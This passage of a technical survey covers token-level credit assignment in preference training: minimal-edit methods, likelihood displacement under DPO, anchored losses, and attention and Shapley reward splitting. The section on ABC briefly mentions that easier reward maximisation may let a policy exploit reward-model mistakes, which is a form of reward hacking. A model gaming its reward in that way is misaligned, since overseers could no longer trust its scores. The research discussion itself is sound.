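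$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(\text{Canberra} \mid \dots) + 0.5 \log \pi_\theta(\text{Sydney} \mid \dots)$$

where the dots stand for the prompt and "The capital of Australia is". The penalty on "Sydney" applies only if the policy gives it a probability above about 55%.

Guo and colleagues also tested FIGA without this filter. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, averaged 31.7 across seven measures, and FIGA averaged 34.9. Using no penalties gave an average of 34.2, but penalizing every removed word gave 28.1. The drop was broad and included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where accuracy fell from 40.8% to 28.1%. Guessing would give 25%.

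This could mean that many removed words were harmless, as the critics of edit distance would expect. The loss function may also be part of the cause. Its logarithm has no lower limit as a probability approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the probability of words that the policy would hardly ever write. Guo and colleagues introduced the filter because training on negative examples is often unstable. The experiment shows that unfiltered edit labels can harm training with this loss, but it can't show how many of the labels are wrong.

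The positive labels did better. With penalties switched off, using edit distance to identify the added words gave a higher average (34.2) than taking every word absent from the original (32.7) or asking ChatGPT which words mattered (31.6). Roughly 70% of each lead comes from one test, TruthfulQA, but on this evidence edit distance is a reasonable way to find words worth imitating.

FIGA did less well in other papers' experiments. On question answering, models trained with FIGA scored below the starting model in tests by Jiang and colleagues (55.8% against 59.0%) and Chen and colleagues (54.9% against 58.9%). Rivalry probably doesn't explain the second result, because two researchers worked on both FIGA and RLMEC, Chen and colleagues' method.

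**TLCR** uses GPT-4's edits to train a scoring model, called a discriminator, on individual tokens. The target is 1 for added tokens, 0 for removed ones and 0.5 for unchanged ones. If $D$ is the discriminator's output, the reward in PPO is $2D-1$. A perfectly trained discriminator would output the average target for a token in its context, and the reward would then be

$$r_t = 2D - 1 = P(\text{added}) - P(\text{removed})$$

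This lets the method cancel some of the noise. If GPT-4 changes "chosen" to "selected" as often as it does the reverse, both words get a reward of about zero. But if GPT-4 consistently replaces one with the other, the policy will learn that preference whether or not people share it.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, TLCR scored 5.04. A version with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 scored 4.89, and PPO with one reward per response scored 4.68. Positive and negative rewards were both necessary, because the policy wrote longer answers to collect more positive tokens when there were no negative rewards, and shorter answers to avoid negative tokens when there were no positive ones.

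**BMC** keeps the DPO loss but multiplies the log-ratio of each edited token by

$$\lambda_t = 1 + \min\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; \delta\Big)$$

Unchanged tokens have a weight of 1. With $\delta = 3$, an edited word that the policy gives a probability of 90% has a weight of 2.1, and one at 20% has the maximum weight of 4. Giving less probable words more weight makes sense for added words, because a low probability means that the policy has not yet fully learned to produce them.

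Jiang and colleagues found during training that the first token of a wrong phrase tends to have a low probability and the following ones a higher probability. If the answer wrongly named Port Moresby as the capital, "Port" might be improbable, but "Moresby" would be highly probable after it. When BMC penalizes the removed words, it therefore concentrates the penalty on "Port".

FIGA does the opposite. Its filter would penalize "Moresby" but not "Port". Both papers report that their choice helped, so a removed word's probability is not a consistent measure of its importance. The difference may come from the losses. DPO's gradient shrinks once the policy clearly prefers the edited version, which makes penalizing improbable words safer than it is in FIGA.

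Jiang and colleagues also tested the edited pairs and the extra weights separately. The last column shows the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison that corrects for answer length.

| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| Original pairs, extra weights | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
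| Edited pairs, ordinary DPO | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Edited pairs, extra weights | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

The edited pairs contribute more than the weights in every column, although pairs with very small differences can cause problems in DPO. On Arena-Hard, another automatic comparison, the gain shrank to 0.5 percentage points, with BMC at 18.1% and DPO at 17.6%.

The results of Xu and colleagues also favour edited pairs, but *TLCR* reports a conflicting result. When *TLCR* trained an ordinary reward model on GPT-4's edited pairs and used it in PPO, the policy scored 4.21 on MT-Bench, below the 4.68 from the original pairs. Perhaps this is because the reward model learned to recognize GPT-4's small revisions and then had to judge new answers that differ in many other ways. DPO avoids this problem because it has no separate reward model, but Xu and colleagues' version did have one, so the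 conflict remains unexplained.

### What the edits cost

Jiang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's edits cost $44 for about 15,700 question-answering pairs and $876 for about 61,100 general-instruction pairs, at the prices of the time. The second figure is about 1.4 cents per pair. The workers who marked errors for QA-Feedback earned $1.65 per question, more than a hundred times that amount.

A developer could spend even less by using an open model as the editor. With Llama3-70B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 21.8%, almost as high as the 22.4% with GPT-4. Editing the first 20% of the pairs produced the largest improvement, so a developer with a small budget needn't edit them all.

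The methods require different amounts of computation. BMC adds less than 1% to training time, because DPO already computes the probabilities BMC needs. FIGA needs a reward model to select its training examples, but not during training. TLCR and the method of Xu and colleagues replace the usual reward model with one that scores tokens, which takes about the same amount of computation to run.

RLMEC is more demanding because its rewriter is as large as the policy and must both score the policy's solutions and write corrected ones. A larger rewriter isn't necessarily better. The 7-billion-parameter policy reached 62.1% on question answering with a rewriter of its own size and 61.3% with one of 13 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues suggest that a rewriter built from the same model as the policy gives more suitable signals. RLMEC also needs a correct solution for every question, which rules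 out most open-ended requests.

### Whether the edits are improvements

All five methods assume that the edited response is better than the original. Xu and colleagues state this assumption, but they don't report having humans check Claude's edits.

The other papers offer indirect evidence:

- Chen and colleagues compared the rewritten solutions with known answers. This is a sound test of the final answer, though it can't show whether every change was necessary.
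- Guo and colleagues scored the revisions with a reward model. The average rose from −1.07 to 1.78, against 3.94 for the reference answers, so the edits closed a little over half of the gap.
- *TLCR* reports that the discriminator predicted token labels with 81.4% accuracy and treats this as evidence of agreement with human preferences. But the labels came from GPT-4's edits, so the figure measures agreement with GPT-4. Five people did compare the trained models' answers to 100 prompts and chose TLCR's 45% of the time out of four options, but they did not judge the edits.
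- Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 edit the rejected responses with and without access to the chosen ones. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 22.4% with access and 19.8% without it, and they suggest that an editor without a reference may make wrong changes. Claude worked without one in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

The edits were also larger than "minimal" suggests. ChatGPT's revisions for FIGA averaged 39 operations, about half the number needed to turn the original into the reference answer. Jiang and colleagues sorted their general instruction pairs into six groups by edit distance, on a scale where 0 means identical. Even in the closest group, editing only reduced the average distance from 0.57 to 0.45. With so many changes, some of the marked words are probably paraphrases or adjustments to fit another edit.

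Edited pairs are as easy to inspect as the chains of revisions, but this advantage disappears when a model turns the edits into scores. In one example from *TLCR*, the discriminator gave "samoosa" a negative score, which the paper attributes to an apparent spelling error, though "samoosa" is a normal spelling in South Africa. The score identifies the penalized word but not the reason, so the paper's explanation is a guess, and the penalty itself is doubtful.

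These experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Current models probably make fewer mistakes when they edit, but they may still change too much. In StepFun's test, GPT-6 found fault with most of the responses that annotators had accepted. If an editing model revises sound passages this readily, edit distance will label the words it removes as errors. Letting the model leave a response unchanged helps. When Jiang and colleagues did this, GPT-4 left 31% of the question-answering responses and 43% of the mathematics responses unchanged because they were already good enough.

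## Training on pairs that are almost identical

A minimal edit shows what was wrong with a response, and Jiang and colleagues got better results from DPO with edited pairs than with the original ones. But DPO can also fail on pairs that differ very little. When CH-Wang and colleagues applied it to single steps from their chains of revisions, they found that training could "exhibit catastrophic degeneration". A pair with one clear difference shows which response should become more probable relative to the other, but not whether either should become more probable overall.

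### What the loss measures

Suppose the chosen response names Canberra, the rejected one names Sydney, and each word is one token. Let $\ell(w \mid c)$ be the log-ratio of word $w$ after text $c$. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, with

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{Canberra} \mid p) - \ell(\text{Sydney} \mid p) + \sum_{t=7}^{18}\big[\ell(y_t \mid c^w_t) - \ell(y_t \mid c^l_t)\big]$$

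Here $p$ is the prompt followed by "The capital of Australia is", and $c^w_t$ and $c^l_t$ are the texts before word $t$ in the chosen and rejected responses. The direct contrast is between the two cities. As in the chains of revisions, the terms for the words before the city cancel, but those for the twelve identical words after it may not cancel exactly.

The table uses invented numbers for the city and assumes that the later words contribute nothing. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

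| | Canberra | Sydney | Any other word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.693 |
| Canberra gains | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.621 |
| Canberra loses | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.621 |

Training lowers the loss by the same amount in the last two rows, because "Canberra" ends up nine times as probable as "Sydney" in both. But in the last row, the correct answer has lost a quarter of its probability. If most of the other 50% is on "Melbourne", the model has replaced one wrong answer with another.

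Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The loss falls during training, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses. This is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. It also happens without edited pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both probabilities falling when a small model trains on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, while probability shifts to outputs that the model was already likely to produce.

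### How the right answer loses probability

A language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so a change that lowers one word's probability can lower those of other words too, including "Canberra". If training could adjust each word's score separately, the probability of "Canberra" would always rise.

Suppose, for example, that the model gives the later word "1908" a probability of 90% after "Canberra" and 60% after "Sydney", and that training can change only one score for "1908", shared by both contexts. Lowering that score by 1 reduces the probabilities to 77% and 36%. The log-probability falls by 0.16 in the chosen response and by 0.52 in the rejected one, so $\Delta$ rises by 0.36. The loss falls even though the model has become less sure of a correct date. Real models can adjust the two probabilities more independently, but both still depend on mostly the same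 parameters.

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) also studied pairs that differ in one token. According to Razin and colleagues, the paper proposed a small edit distance between the responses as a cause of displacement.

Razin and colleagues' theory explains how the city itself can lose probability. A language model condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. It scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of this embedding and the word's own vector. For one-word responses, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's.

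Suppose these vectors have only two numbers, one for how Australian a word is and one for how strongly it suggests a seat of government. "Canberra" is (3, 1), "Sydney" is (3, −1) and "Ottawa" is (0, 3). Subtracting "Sydney" from "Canberra" leaves (0, 2), because the Australian part cancels. Moving the hidden embedding by that amount adds 2 to Canberra's score and takes 2 from Sydney's, but adds 6 to Ottawa's. If the three words started at 60%, 30% and 1%, and the remaining words keep their scores, the new probabilities are 52%, 0.5% and 47%. Training on this pair teaches the model to prefer capitals, whether or not they are in Australia.

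In general, when DPO trains a model to prefer one word $y^+$ to another word $y^-$, the log-probability of $y^+$ rises more slowly, or falls faster, the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle + \sum_{z \neq y^+,\,y^-} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

$W$ is a word's vector. The first term measures how similar the two words are, and the sum measures the effect of other words, such as "Ottawa". The theory makes the considerable simplification that training can set hidden embeddings freely. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradients. To a first approximation, a small training step on one pair widens the gap between the responses, but it lowers the probability of a token in the chosen response whenever that token's gradient points against the gradient of the gap.

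Razin and colleagues tested the simplest case by training models on a single prompt with one-token responses. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then applied DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen and rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | mainly forms of "Yes" |
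| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", forms of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | other forms of "Yes" |

The last row is harmless, since "yes" is as good an answer as "Yes". Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and they call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses. A falling probability for the chosen response is therefore a reason to check which responses have gained probability, but it doesn't prove that training has failed.

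### Similar words or similar embeddings

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of risk called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $S^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

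To compare CHES with edit distance, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by each measure. They trained models with DPO on 512 pairs from each of five points in each ranking. The CHES ranking matched the severity of displacement perfectly, with chosen responses losing more probability as the score rose. Edit distance did not indicate how severe displacement would be, since the chosen responses became more probable at almost every point in its ranking, including among the more similar pairs.

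Part of the success of CHES may come from length, because pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score higher. One-word edits should still count as risky under both CHES and edit distance. In the Australia pair, the two sums are almost the same, so the CHES score is close to zero, the highest possible score for sums of equal magnitude. The two measures differ on ordinary pairs, where responses can share few words and still have similar representations in the model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to similar responses but measure similarity in different ways.

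Training on nearly identical pairs can weaken the behavior it is meant to teach. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The training was meant to teach only refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

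Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a term that trains the model to imitate good responses did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back, so the filter has to discard about 85% of the pairs. A developer who has paid for minimal edits would be discarding pairs because they are similar, which is what makes them informative, so changing the loss is the more natural remedy.

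### Protecting the chosen response

DPO-Positive, the loss proposed in *Smaug*, adds a penalty that applies when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the total log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_w - \ell_l - \lambda \max(0, -\ell_w)\big]\Big)$$

In the table of invented numbers, setting $\lambda = 10$ leaves the loss at 0.621 in the row where "Canberra" becomes more probable. In the row where it becomes less probable, the loss rises to 0.764, which is higher than before training, so the model can no longer reduce the loss by making both cities less probable.

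However, the penalty depends on the total for the whole response, so gains on easy words can hide a loss on "Canberra". *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability approaches zero, and that rejected responses still dominate training.

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the protection to individual tokens in *TAB-PO*. Their models extract information from text as structured records, where a correct and an incorrect record may differ in one label and share all their brackets and field names. They built rejected records by changing a label or link, or by adding or deleting an entry, often copying mistakes that the model had made on other data. Their loss uses confidence to find tokens that need protection, rather than tokens that are wrong. It adds an imitation term to DPO only for chosen tokens whose probability is below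 a threshold. In the Australia answer, the term would apply to "Canberra" if its probability fell below the threshold, but probably not to "1908", which has a probability of 90%.

The table shows the average change in F1 across six models after preference training. F1 is a measure of accuracy out of 100.

| Loss | Labels in clinical messages | Relations in scientific texts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.6 |
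| DPO-Positive | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +7.9 |

Ordinary DPO barely helped on these pairs, though it didn't collapse, and DPO-Positive did only slightly better. TAB-PO's lead is large, but some of it may come from extra training in writing correct records, since the main comparison has no version of DPO that also trains the model to imitate every token. But Fodeh and colleagues report that performance dropped when the threshold was too permissive or too restrictive, which suggests that the choice of tokens matters.

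Protecting the chosen response's probability can also lower scores where displacement does little harm. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures with ordinary DPO. Adding an imitation term for the whole chosen response reduced these scores to 4.25 and 8.45. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by one may well go to another. This is less likely for a question about a capital or a label in a record, which has few good answers.

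Another idea is to ignore the words that both responses share. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue about autism intervention, tried this and found that the score on its sycophancy benchmark fell from 92.31 with its usual method to 87.91. The answers also became longer and more repetitive. The paper's explanation is that shared words act as anchors for the rest of the response. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) recommends a milder version that removes only the most frequent token types from DPO's score, on the grounds that they carry little information about preference. That would remove words like "the" from the Australia pair but probably keep "1908".

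### Choosing the direction

Protecting the chosen response makes sense only if it is better than what the model already writes. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* builds its losses on this point. A model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 gains nothing from making an 8 more probable, even if the 8 was preferred to a 6. The paper introduces two losses for the two situations, with $r = \beta\ell$ as the reward of a response:

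$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero is for chosen responses that are better than the model's own. At first it raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one with equal force, as DPO does. Once the rejected response has fallen a long way, lowering it further hardly improves the loss, so further improvement comes mainly from raising the chosen response. APO-down is for chosen responses that are worse than the model's own. At first it lowers only the rejected response, then starts to lower the chosen one too as the gap between them grows.

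To test the losses, the researchers had GPT-4-turbo revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts. For comparison, they had it judge pairs of Llama's answers. The table gives the gain in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The first figure is for the best of 18 checkpoints, and the figure in brackets is the average of all 18.

| Loss | Revised pairs | Judged pairs |
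|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 (−1.68) | +4.00 (+0.56) |
| APO-zero | +7.65 (+2.93) | +4.65 (+0.02) |
| APO-down | −1.05 (−5.22) | +3.65 (+1.60) |

A developer using DPO would conclude that revision wasn't worth the money. With APO-zero, the revised pairs gave the best result in the experiment. Pairing Llama's answers with fresh ones from GPT-4-turbo lowered the score under both DPO and APO-zero, so the benefit didn't come simply from GPT-4-turbo's better answers. The size of the advantage is less certain. On a later edition of the test, revised pairs raised the score by 5.05 points with DPO and 5.95 with APO-zero. On AlpacaEval 2, the best result came from judged pairs.

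During training, DPO's rewards on held-out pairs first rose like those of APO-zero and then fell like those of APO-down, which helps to explain its weak results. The fall is in the wrong direction when the revised answers are better than the model's own.

However, these revisions differed from the originals by 1,108 characters on average, nearly as much as two answers that Llama wrote independently (1,258). The experiment supports targeted revision, but it doesn't test pairs that are almost identical, such as two answers that differ in one word.

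In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) paired correct answers about regulations with copies in which they had corrupted one detail, for example by changing a pressure limit from 70 to 75 megapascals or "shall" to "should". A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs got 11% of details wrong, compared with 15% after DPO on ordinary pairs and 28% before training. The method also trains the model to imitate correct quotations, but the error rate was still only 12% without that part, so ordinary DPO can work on pairs that differ in a single detail.

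Liu and colleagues credit the concentration of the gradient, which was 3.8 times as large at the changed tokens as at the others. Even so, Fodeh and colleagues can be right that DPO spreads the training signal over unimportant tokens. If the same ratio held in the Australia pair, the city would receive 3.8 units of gradient and the other 17 words one unit each, so the city would get under a fifth of the total. Concentration also doesn't guarantee the right direction, since a gradient that falls entirely on the two cities can still lower the probability of both.

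Small differences between responses therefore make DPO more likely to fail, but they are not enough to cause failure on their own. The damage depends on whether a bad alternative could become the most probable answer. In the regulatory task, the correct value is in the document given to the model, so it may stay the most probable answer even if its probability falls somewhat. A model trained on pairs of refusals has an obvious alternative, which is to comply. As a repair, raising the chosen response's probability helps only if that response is better than what the model would write anyway.

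The evidence from human feedback fits this account only partly. CH-Wang and colleagues tried DPO, DPO-Positive, APO-zero and APO-down on each kind of pair. On validation data, APO-down did best for every kind of revision pair, and DPO did best for ordinary A/B pairs. This looks like the reverse of the experiment with GPT-4-turbo's revisions, where APO-down did worst. One difference is that in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, Llama revised its own answers and had already learned to imitate the final rewrites. A version from the middle of a revision chain could then be worse than what the model wrote after that training, which is the situation APO-down is meant for.

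But the imitation had not improved the model's rating, and APO-down also performed best on pairs whose chosen response was the final rewrite. Its success can't come from keeping the chosen response's probability from falling either, because it never raises that probability as strongly as it lowers the rejected response's. Recording which responses gain probability under each loss would show whether catastrophic displacement or something else caused DPO's collapse on these pairs.

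## Attention weights of the reward model as token rewards

Minimal edits and human marks both require a person or another language model to look for the faults in a response. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) avoid this extra work by dividing the reward model's score among the tokens according to its attention weights, which the model already computes when it scores the response. They call the method Attention Based Credit (ABC).

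### Where the weights come from

Nearly all current language models, and the reward models built from them, are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step in each layer that lets one position draw on others. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It then compares the query $q_t$ of position $t$ with the key $k_i$ of each position $i$ and turns the results into weights:

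$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{e^{\langle q_t, k_i \rangle / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\langle q_t, k_j \rangle / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. If the exponents for three positions are 0, 1.8 and 1.1, the weights are about 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The weights are always positive and add up to one. The output at position $t$ is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. Each layer has several attention heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

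A reward model of this kind predicts its score from the vector at the final token. ABC therefore takes the last layer's attention weights from the final token to the other positions and averages them over the heads. It ignores the weights on the prompt and rescales those on the response to add up to one. Chan and colleagues chose the last layer because they considered it the most relevant to the score, but leave open whether particular heads or layers would work better.

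### Dividing the reward

Let $r$ be the reward for the whole response, $\alpha_t$ the rescaled weight of token $t$, and $T$ the position of the last token. Token $t$ receives

$$\hat{r}_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}(t = T)\, r$$

along with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. This $\beta$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO. At 0, the whole reward arrives at the last token, as in ordinary PPO. At 1, attention alone decides the split, so a three-token response with a reward of 2.0 and weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 earns 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6.

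ABC needs almost no extra computation, because the reward model calculates the weights anyway. The main practical restriction is that the reward model and the policy must divide text into the same tokens. This makes it harder to use a publicly available reward model built for a different policy.

### Whether the best policy stays the same

The shares in the example add up to 2.0, the original reward. Every response's shares add up to its original reward, because the weights add up to one. If training doesn't discount later rewards, every response has the same total reward as before, so the best policy is also the same. This holds for any weights that add up to one, even random ones.

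The rescaling is essential. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and another has a reward of 2, but half of the attention falls on the prompt for the first and only a tenth for the second. Without rescaling, the first answer's token rewards would add up to 1.5 and the second's to 1.8, and training would favour the worse answer. Chan and colleagues used no discounting, which could also change the order because the same reward would count more at an early token than at a late one.

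Their own proof treats ABC as a shift of the rewards by a potential $\Phi$, known as potential-based shaping, and cites a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that such shifts preserve the best policy. Chan and colleagues define the potential for the text up to token $t$ as the reward multiplied by the attention weight accumulated so far:

$$\Phi(s_t) = r \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_i$$

The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the text so far, but $r$ and the weights come from the finished response. After "The capital of Australia is", the response may still earn −2 with Sydney or +2 with Canberra, so the formula gives the same unfinished text two different potentials. Chan and colleagues define $r$ through the completion that the policy would write, which is unique if the policy always picks its most probable token. For sampled responses they suggest taking expectations, but the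 rewards in training come from the single response that was sampled. They also note that their proof does not cover $\beta = 1$, which gave the highest reward when they compared values of $\beta$ on one task. The simpler argument from equal totals covers both sampled responses and $\beta = 1$.

Even if ABC keeps the same best policy, PPO may not find it. A token's advantage depends only on the rewards that arrive at that token or later. Ignoring earlier rewards is normally harmless because they can't depend on later choices, but under ABC they can. If nearly all the attention fell on the opening "The", the Sydney answer would receive most of its −2, and the Canberra answer most of its +2, at that first word. Little reward would be left when the policy chose the city, so PPO would learn little about that choice.

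With poor weights, the model could even learn the wrong thing. Suppose a correct answer with a reward of 2 has a tenth of its weight on the city and the words after it, while a vague answer with a reward of 1 has half of its weight from the same point on. From that point, the correct answer earns 0.2 and the vague one 0.5, so PPO would favour the vague one. Poor weights don't change the target of training and may only make learning slower or less stable, but in a bad case they can steer PPO away from the target.

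### One sign for every token

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share of the reward has the same sign as the total. The Australia answer has a total of −2. If "Sydney" has a weight of 0.6, "1908" has 0.3 and the other words share 0.1, the penalty is −1.2 for the wrong city, −0.6 for the correct date and −0.2 for the rest. ABC therefore penalizes the second sentence even though it is true, and *S2T-RLHF* would do the same if it gave that sentence any positive weight.

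Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They point out that a response with both good and bad parts tends to have a total reward near zero, so its tokens receive only small rewards. This protects the good parts but barely penalizes the bad ones.

The sign of the total is partly arbitrary, since only the gaps between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry model. If every score were ten points higher, the Sydney answer would score 8 instead of −2, and "Sydney", the word with the most attention, would receive +4.8. PPO's value function can learn to expect the extra points, so this needn't ruin training. But a developer can't tell from the sign of a token's reward whether the token is good or bad.

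### Faster learning, with or without attention

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO, which pays the reward at the end, and with an even split, which gives every token the same share. They used three tasks:

- **Film reviews.** GPT-2 continues a review, and a sentiment classifier rewards positive ones.
- **Summaries.** GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarizes Reddit posts. The reward model learned from human comparisons.
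- **Dialogue.** A 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answers single requests. Its 3-billion-parameter reward model learned from Anthropic's data on helpfulness.

The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Reward at the end | Even split | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
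| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

These averages depend on how fast a policy learns as well as on how good it becomes. On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's best level in less than half as many steps. On summaries, the intervals overlap. On dialogue, the even split achieved six sevenths of ABC's gain without any information about which tokens matter. Attention therefore has a large advantage over an even split only on film reviews, perhaps because a few words like "powerful" can determine whether a review is positive.

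On AlpacaEval 2, the ABC policy's dialogue responses beat those of ordinary PPO 69.3% of the time. Chan and colleagues report no such comparison with the even split, so it is unclear how much of this substantial difference came from attention.

Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. As reviews got longer, more runs of ordinary PPO failed, often after finding a good policy, while the even split and ABC both remained stable. Like the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, this suggests that the benefit comes from how frequent the rewards are rather than where they are placed. Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for settings that might have stabilized ordinary PPO.

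The best evidence that the reward model's attention matters comes from a variant that used the policy's attention instead. On film reviews, this variant did slightly better than splitting the reward evenly across tokens, but only about as well as ordinary PPO. The reward model's attention weights therefore contained useful information about sentiment that the policy's did not.

Chan and colleagues ran all the experiments on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory, and they call the dialogue task a proof of concept. They also warn that making the reward easier to maximize could make the reward model's mistakes easier to exploit. They saw no more of this exploitation with ABC than with ordinary PPO, but did not study it fully.

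### Whether attention explains the score

Before ABC, researchers already disputed whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers in objecting that attention does not guarantee fair credit. Refuting an argument against attention does not by itself show that attention explains a prediction, as the double negative in the reply's title suggests.

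Attention weights can misrepresent how tokens affect the reward. Suppose a reward model multiplies one number per token by the token's attention weight and adds the results. If the numbers are −10, 5 and 0 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens contribute −1, +3 and 0, for a reward of 2.0. ABC would give them 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. The first token gets positive credit even though it lowered the reward, and the last gets more than the first even though it contributed nothing. An attention weight measures how much the model uses a position, but the effect on the reward also depends on the value at that position.

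Cao and colleagues also object to relying on the final layer, since much of the processing that determines the score happens in earlier ones. By the last layer, the vector at a full stop may contain a summary of the whole sentence. A high weight on the full stop could then be due to a wrong word much earlier, but ABC would give the credit to the full stop. In one of their examples, a film review containing the phrase "a deeply powerful and moving story", ABC gave much of the reward to the final full stop and almost none to crucial earlier words. One example can't show how common this is, but a method that puts most of the reward on the last few tokens differs little from ordinary PPO.

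Even a perfect explanation of the score would explain only the reward model's judgment, not the annotators'. The reward model that Cao and colleagues trained for summaries predicted about 74% of human choices correctly. When such a model gives a summary a low score for a bad reason, accurate credit assignment will identify the words that led to that score.

### Shapley values

SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) replaces attention with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The Shapley value of a player is the average difference it makes when the players join in every possible order. In SCAR, the players are the segments of a response. If $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for a version with only the segments in $S$ and blanks in place of the others, segment $u_i$ out of $N$ receives

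$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni u_i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{u_i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Australia answer has three segments: the opening words "The capital of Australia is", the word "Sydney", and the second sentence. Suppose the reward model gives a blank text 0, subtracts 3 if the text contains both the opening and "Sydney", and adds 1 if it contains the second sentence. The table shows how much the score changes when each segment is added.

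| Order of joining | Opening | "Sydney" | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, "Sydney", second sentence | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| Opening, second sentence, "Sydney" | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| "Sydney", opening, second sentence | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| "Sydney", second sentence, opening | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| Second sentence, opening, "Sydney" | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| Second sentence, "Sydney", opening | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1 |

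The averages add up to −2, the score of the whole answer. Unlike attention, Shapley values give the true second sentence a positive reward even though the total is negative. But they divide the penalty for the mistake equally between "Sydney" and the harmless words before it, because neither is wrong without the other. An annotator would mark only "Sydney", since the question already asks for the capital of Australia.

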